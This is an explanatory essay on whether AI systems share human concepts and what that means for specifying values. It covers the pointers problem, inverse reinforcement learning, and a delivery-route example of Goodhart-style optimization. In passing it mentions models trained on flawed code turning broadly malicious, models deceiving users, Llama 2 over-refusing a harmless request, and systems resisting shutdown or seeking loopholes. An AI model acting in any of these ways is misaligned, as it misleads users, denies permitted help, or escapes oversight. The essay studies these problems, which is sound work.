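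In the pessimistic case, AI systems use mostly human concepts only for a stage of their development. Christiano and colleagues suggest that models may become harder to understand as they reach and pass human ability, even if they use mostly human concepts before then. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and AI concepts to widen, because a superhuman system by definition does things that people don't yet know how to do. They also point to adversarial examples and to meaningless changes in a prompt that completely alter a model's answer.

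The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* takes a position between these two. Once a system can reliably recognize dogs or round things, the features people use may already be the best way to do it, so a more capable system would have little reason to change those concepts. Theoretical concepts are more likely to change, because people themselves keep replacing them, as they have replaced all of physics since ancient Greece while keeping the same concept of a dog. The essay also predicts that AI systems will invent concepts for special purposes, as people did for chess. By this reasoning, concepts of color and space should be fairly stable, while kin concepts might last only in systems that deal with families.

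An AI that adds new concepts to human ones is much easier to question than an AI that loses human ones. AlphaZero is evidence that AIs can add concepts, since it shared many with grandmasters and also had some they lacked. The evidence for loss is weaker, because the small agents whose English color words drifted during a game didn't need to keep predicting English speakers. A model that still has to understand people's requests would probably keep human concepts somewhere, even if it planned its actions using different ones.

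But keeping human concepts doesn't ensure honest reports. To act as a human simulator, a reporter needs to know how people apply words such as "diamond" and "safe", including when the camera misleads them. Training on human text provides that knowledge, so it makes it easier to imitate human judgments as well as to translate what the AI knows.

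## If the concepts differ: telling an AI what we value

People tell AI systems what they want in words such as "safe", "fair" and "family". If a system's concepts differ from theirs, it might follow an instruction faithfully and still do something they would hate. The argument for this worry has three premises:

1. What people value depends on human concepts.
2. An AI system applies its own concepts when it acts on what people tell it.
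3. A difference in boundaries is enough to give the system a different goal.

Each premise holds in some cases and fails in others, and the danger comes from cases where all three hold at once.

### Values that depend on concepts

Young children think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to illustrate the first premise. A child and an adult may both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about which shares are equal, because the child has no concept of volume.

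John Wentworth, who also formulated the natural abstraction hypothesis, made the premise more precise in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). What people want usually concerns things they infer, such as other people's feelings, rather than what they see and hear. These inferred things are latent variables in their model of the world. For example, someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, and not just want to believe it, even though they may never find out.

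These variables belong to a person's model, and the model may be wrong. If someone values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, nothing in the world can satisfy that value. An AI that adopted the person's model would make bad predictions. If it keeps its own model, it has to work out which parts of its own model, if any, the person's concepts refer to. Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*.

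Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't solve this problem. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds, one of which includes a genocide in a distant country. The person may not notice the genocide. If a picture of a news report does show mass graves, the person will rank that world low, but the AI may learn only that people dislike seeing mass graves in the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions works no better if they can't predict the effects. Some actions may not fit their concepts at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted premodern people's concepts.

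### Inferring what someone wants

An AI can also learn values by watching what people do. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, it infers a *reward function* from someone's behavior, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. The usual method assumes that people choose nearly the best actions available, given how the world really works. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) showed how this assumption fails when people leave something out of how they understand the situation.

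One study used mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and large blue blocks. People could walk through some lighter blue squares in the blocks, but a person who hasn't noticed those squares treats each block as solid. The pink goal is like a good bakery in a courtyard that people can reach only through an unlocked building, and the yellow goal is like a fast-food restaurant on the street. Someone who prefers the bakery but thinks the building is locked will go to the restaurant.

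Rane and colleagues had one program infer only the rewards, R, and another infer the rewards together with the person's own idea of how the maze works, T′:

P(R, T′ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T′) P(R, T′)

A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a person walks through three mazes. In the first, the way to the pink goal is open, and they choose it. In the other two, they could reach the pink goal only by a shortcut, and they choose the yellow one. Assume people choose the goal they prefer nine times out of ten when they think they can reach both.

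| The person | Probability of these three choices |
|---|---|
| Prefers pink, knows the shortcuts | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Prefers pink, doesn't know them | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Prefers yellow, knows the shortcuts | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Prefers yellow, doesn't know them | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

A program that assumes everyone knows the shortcuts compares only the first and third rows, and gives a 90 percent probability that the person prefers yellow. A program that considers all four rows, starting with equal odds, gives an 83 percent probability that the person prefers pink. The two programs in the study disagreed in the same way.

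The researchers also give a limit on how much worse a system can do on the real task if it ignores the person's concepts:

|V₁ − V₂| ≤ [γ R_max / (1 − γ)²] × max ‖T − T′‖₁

V₁ and V₂ are the total rewards that the system earns with and without taking the person's concepts into account. R_max is the largest single reward, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The last term is the largest gap between the real effects of an action and the effects the person expects. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so the possible error grows quickly as the system looks further ahead.

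But the formula gives only an upper limit. A person who overlooks a shortcut is completely wrong about what happens when they walk into it, so the last term takes its maximum value, 2. With γ at 0.9, the limit is then 180 times the largest reward, although no two ways of acting can differ in value by more than 20 times that reward. The formula therefore allows for a large error in the maze, but the evidence that one occurs comes from the simulations.

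Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. In the three easy cases, 98 or 99 percent answered correctly. In the hard case, where the walker preferred pink but didn't know the shortcuts, 70 percent did. The answers correlated more closely with the program that considered concepts (0.97) than with the one that didn't (0.76), but these figures come from only four cases. The researchers had told participants in the instructions that a goal may seem out of reach to someone who isn't paying attention to the shortcuts. So the study shows that people can use this explanation, but it doesn't show whether they would think of it themselves.

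The practical lesson is still sound. If people don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible, an AI shouldn't conclude that they don't want it. But the researchers told their program in advance which distinction a person might be missing, and in real life it could be any of countless distinctions. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) adds that a reward function reduces values to a single scale and loses the hierarchy among them. A system might learn how much someone wants to exercise but not that they want to do it for their health, and so keep urging them to run on an injured knee.

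### Learning values from human-like similarities

Later experiments tested whether a system learns values better if it treats things as similar when people do. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, collected human ratings of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. They took similarities between the actions from 16 models that turn text into lists of numbers and from four versions of GPT, and gave each set of similarities to a simple learning program. The program learned on 25 of the actions by repeatedly choosing one and receiving a score based on its human rating. The researchers then tested it on the other 25.

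Programs with more human-like similarities chose better actions in both stages, and chose fewer bad ones while still learning. This held for morality and for most of the ten values tested, including honesty and fairness. The exception was how difficult an action is, where human-like similarities made no significant difference on new actions, perhaps because difficulty depends on who is acting. Human-like similarities also didn't help programs learn the number of characters in each description, so they don't help with every task.

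The theory behind the experiment explains why similarity matters. Suppose a program knows the ratings y₁ and y₂ of two actions whose similarity to each other is p, and a new action has similarity c to both. Its prediction for the new action is

c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p)

Suppose stealing candy and stealing a toy are both rated −50, their similarity to each other (p) is 0.6, and the similarity of stealing a pen to each of them (c) is 0.8. The program then predicts −50 for stealing a pen. If it underestimates c by 0.2, it predicts −37.5, which is 12.5 points too lenient. Underestimating p by 0.2 causes an error of only about 7 points. Wynn and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. Matching people's judgments of how similar new actions are to familiar ones mattered more than matching their judgments of how similar the familiar ones are to each other.

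In the study's simulations, a program whose similarities were too unlike human ones did worse than one that ignored similarity altogether. This is good evidence that representational similarity helps. But the study measured average scores, so it doesn't show whether the programs separated acceptable from unacceptable actions in the same place people do. All the actions also came from the justice category of a single data set.

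### Does an AI apply its own concepts?

The best-known argument for the second premise is a response to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. He suggested training machines to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then making human happiness the basic goal of more intelligent machines. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard had already replied that a superintelligent machine would easily tell these from human faces.

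Yudkowsky agrees that the AI could tell smiles from molecular faces, but denies that it would therefore put them in different categories. Its training examples would include smiles, frowns, cats and cars, but no molecular faces, so they would fit both a concept of "smile" that includes molecular faces and one that excludes them. A picture of four black or white pixels can take 16 forms, which can be divided into smiles and everything else in 65,536 ways. Labeling ten of the forms still leaves 64 concepts that fit. A picture with 65,536 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms, and the number of possible concepts is 2 to the power of that number.

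This is Goodman's problem again, and counting the possible concepts doesn't show which one an AI will learn. Image classifiers label most new photographs as people do, although nearly all the concepts that fit their training data would produce different labels. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for categories that depend on what people want, such as murder. Terri Schiavo was an American woman whose severe brain damage led to a long legal fight over whether to keep her alive. Examples of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach an AI whether removing her life support was murder, because nobody then had to consider such a case.

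Yudkowsky also points out that a perfect concept of a smile would not be enough. A powerful system whose goal was to produce human smiles might wire people's faces into permanent smiles. The mistake would be choosing the wrong concept as a goal, and agreement about that concept's boundaries would not correct it.

Language models have since weakened the second premise. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) points out that GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and that people could get its judgments by asking. He contrasts this with a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works. Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse's magic broom, which follows the order to fill a cauldron so literally that it floods the room. Language models usually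 do what people mean. Barnett concludes that describing human values to a machine is easier than MIRI had suggested.

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, written by a moral philosopher, supports part of this conclusion. It argues that models make sensible decisions for millions of users about which requests to refuse, and that this is strong evidence of one kind of ethical skill.

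The main reply is that understanding human values isn't the same as pursuing them. Barnett quotes Soares as saying that people had always expected that an advanced AI could learn about human values by reading Wikipedia, and that the hard part was making it care. Barnett accepts the distinction and doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares. He argues that there used to be two problems, specifying the goal and making a system adopt it, and that the first now looks much easier, which seems right for familiar cases.

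An AI might also be more likely to adopt a concept that it learns early. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares AI training with evolution, which could not make early humans want to spread their genes as such because they had no concept of genes. Language models learn what "helpful" and "honest" mean before developers train them to behave that way, so the later training can build on those concepts.

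Measurements inside networks haven't settled whether models represent moral categories as people do. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) measured how far apart two models, GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large, place sentences. Sentences about computer science and sentences about Shakespeare were 1.4 to 1.5 times as far apart as sentences on the same subject. For hateful and other tweets about the 2020 US election, the ratio was only 1.01 in both models.

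The models may still be able to tell hateful tweets from others. GPT-OSS-20B represents a sentence with 2,880 numbers. If all of them varied equally and independently, and the two kinds of tweet differed by four standard deviations in just one, a program reading that number could sort about 98 percent of the tweets correctly, yet the ratio of distances would be 1.001. The low ratio means that hatefulness has little effect on the overall arrangement of the tweets, which is unsurprising when they all concern the same election.

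### When one percent is enough

The third premise depends on how a system uses its concepts. Suppose a delivery company tells an AI to use only safe routes. The AI classifies a million routes as safe, but people would call 10,000 of them unsafe, perhaps because they pass a school as the children are leaving. If the AI picks a route at random, it has a 1 percent chance of picking one of those 10,000. If it instead picks the hundred fastest routes, and those 10,000 are faster than all the others, people would call every route it picks unsafe.

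The disputed routes don't have to be much faster than the others. In the table, speeds are assumed to follow a bell curve, and the disputed routes are assumed to have the same spread as the others but a higher average.

| Average advantage of disputed routes (standard deviations) | Disputed routes in a random hundred | Disputed routes in the fastest hundred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 26 |
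| 2 | 1 | 93 |
| 3 | 1 | 100 |

Choosing the fastest route would avoid the disputed ones if they were slower than average, but people often draw a boundary to rule out something tempting. A safety rule matters most when the unsafe option is quicker or cheaper, so the unsafe options an AI mistakes for safe ones are likely to score well. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) argues more generally from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it, that an approximate description of human values is almost never good enough for a system that optimizes hard. Attackers use the same kind of optimization to make adversarial images.

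Carlsmith accepts this reasoning but thinks it applies mainly to systems that forcefully pursue long-term outcomes. He would rather build systems that follow instructions and refuse to take power, which can tolerate more error. An image classifier is useful even though someone can construct pictures that fool it, and an AI with strange concepts could likewise be safe if it behaves well in the situations it meets. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such systems once they are smarter than people, partly because strange concepts make their behavior harder to predict.

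### "Good" outside familiar cases

The same question arises about the concept of "good". *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* considers the view that Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model from 2024, learned a general and perhaps natural concept of goodness. If so, people have more reason to trust AI systems with important decisions. But a model's concept might match the human one in nearly every case examined so far and still diverge from it when a system optimizes strongly for the concept. It would then seem to work until people relied on it. The essay leaves open which is true.

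Commenters on the essay disagree about where the human concept of "good" comes from. One suggests that it is an adaptation to living in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. Human cultures would then share it, but intelligent insects that lived in colonies might not. Another answers that instincts aren't concepts, since people understand both selfishness and altruism without being wholly selfish or wholly altruistic. A third guesses that "good" is not a natural abstraction in general, but might be one for a system that has to predict people. That description fits language models, though what people call good is easiest to predict where they have already said a lot about it.

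Two participants debate this question in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026). One is davidad, who directs a program on safe AI at the British research agency ARIA. He thinks that language models began to grasp what it means to be good, instead of merely reflecting human opinions, at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). He thinks this happened because the most efficient way to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent. According to *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he now believes that some systems are already aligned well enough that it makes sense to work with them.

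His opponent replies that neither people nor models have discovered such a concept, and that human morals fail badly outside ordinary experience. Anyone who had discovered it should be able to say what would make a better constitution, or how to handle abortion and embryo selection. The two disagree about a boundary almost as soon as they discuss a hard case. When davidad suggests that abortion becomes a very serious matter once a fetus could survive outside the womb, the opponent objects that most babies can't survive without their parents either.

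The evidence in the dialogue is thin on both sides. davidad's confidence comes partly from long conversations with language models, and he concedes that models still often deceive their users. His opponent says that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt, but this may be because they apply a concept inconsistently rather than because they lack it. Neither describes an experiment that would settle the matter.

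Yudkowsky and Soares respond to a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Betley's team trained language models to write flawed code and found that the models also began to call themselves Nazis and behave badly in other ways. The models seem to connect very different kinds of bad behavior, which suggests good behavior might also spread from one task to another.

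Yudkowsky and Soares call this minor good news. They doubt that the direction of "goodness" inside a model matches real goodness, because it may give too much weight to what is socially acceptable. Llama 2, for example, refused to explain how to gut a fish on the grounds that this was unethical. That was a 2023 model's mistake about an ordinary case, so it is weak evidence about current models. They also think that nobody knows how to make a system pursue one of its concepts and nothing else, which would be a problem however good the concept was.

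### Whose boundaries?

If people disagree about a boundary, an AI cannot match all of them. Kin terms are a simple example. Suppose a man leaves his money "to be shared equally among my siblings". He has two brothers, and his father's brother has four children. If the will is in English, each brother gets half. In a language with Iroquois-type kin terms, the word for "siblings" also covers these cousins, so a literal reading gives all six people a sixth each.

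Rules about care have the same problem. Suppose a Hindi-speaking family wants an orphan to live with her *tāū*, her father's older brother. An AI that stores the instruction as "uncle" might send her to her mother's brother. Similarly, the English rule "everyone must support their father in old age" could become a duty to support several men if the AI translates "father" as the Hawaiian *makuakane*, which also covers both parents' brothers.

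A system that knows the family tree can apply any of these categories, but it still has to find out which one the speaker meant, and the word alone may not be enough. Speakers of an Iroquois-type language know which of their "siblings" have the same parents as they do, and someone writing a will might mean only those. The meaning also depends on the speaker's purpose, local law and custom, and an AI that treats one language's categories as the real ones will misunderstand some families.

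The meanings of moral words probably vary too, though less visibly. Wynn and colleagues took their ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States, so a program that matched those ratings perfectly would have learned that group's average judgment. *Concept Alignment* notes that societies handle disagreements about values through elections and courts, which keep redefining the boundaries of moral concepts case by case. An AI that kept today's boundaries permanently would cut that process short, even if it had learned them perfectly.

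### Three remedies compared

Developers could train systems on human judgments of similarity, have them ask about borderline cases, or limit how hard they optimize. The delivery company example shows how these approaches differ. The disputed routes in the table have an average advantage of two standard deviations.

| Method | Share of chosen routes that people would call unsafe |
|---|---|
| Take the fastest hundred | 93% |
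| Improve the concept until only 0.1% of routes are disputed, then take the fastest hundred | 34% |
| Choose at random from the fastest tenth | 7.5% |
| Ask people about each candidate first | 0%, if they judge correctly |

Training on similarity judgments improves the concept itself. Experiments by Wynn and colleagues suggest that this helps a system learn values from fewer examples, and Muttenthaler and colleagues found that such training can also improve performance on ordinary tasks. But in this example, removing nine-tenths of the disagreements removes less than two-thirds of the errors, because the AI's search still favors the remaining disagreements.

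An AI can avoid some errors by asking people, without first improving its concept. If it asks about its fastest hundred routes in random order, it needs about 13 questions on average to find one that people accept. If the disputed routes are faster than all the others and it starts with the fastest, it has to ask 10,000 questions before it reaches the others. People do something similar with one another, and *Concept Alignment* argues that AI systems will also have to adjust their concepts through conversation. But people can't answer reliably if they don't know the relevant facts. Someone who sees a map of a route may not know that it passes a school, just as the judges in *Eliciting latent knowledge* may not know that the diamond is gone. For a case such as Terri Schiavo's, people may not have an answer yet.

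Limiting optimization doesn't require a better concept or good answers. If an AI chooses at random from the fastest tenth of its routes, the chance of picking a disputed one is at most 10 percent, because that tenth contains 100,000 routes and only 10,000 routes are disputed. But the AI's choices will usually be slower than if it chose only from the very fastest routes. When the disputed routes have no advantage, the fastest hundred are on average 4.0 standard deviations faster than a typical route, while the fastest tenth are only 1.8 faster. A 10 percent limit also offers little protection if a single wrong choice would be a disaster.

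Carlsmith's proposal limits optimization in another way, by giving systems a strong aversion to certain kinds of action, such as resisting shutdown. This moves the problem to a smaller set of concepts, since a system still has to recognize what counts as resisting. He acknowledges that a system that also has long-term goals might look for the nearest plan that its rules don't forbid.

The methods work better together. A company could train its AI on human judgments, restrict it to choosing at random from the fastest tenth of routes, and have it ask about any route unlike those that people have already approved. The AI would still use its own sense of similarity to judge which routes are unlike the approved ones.
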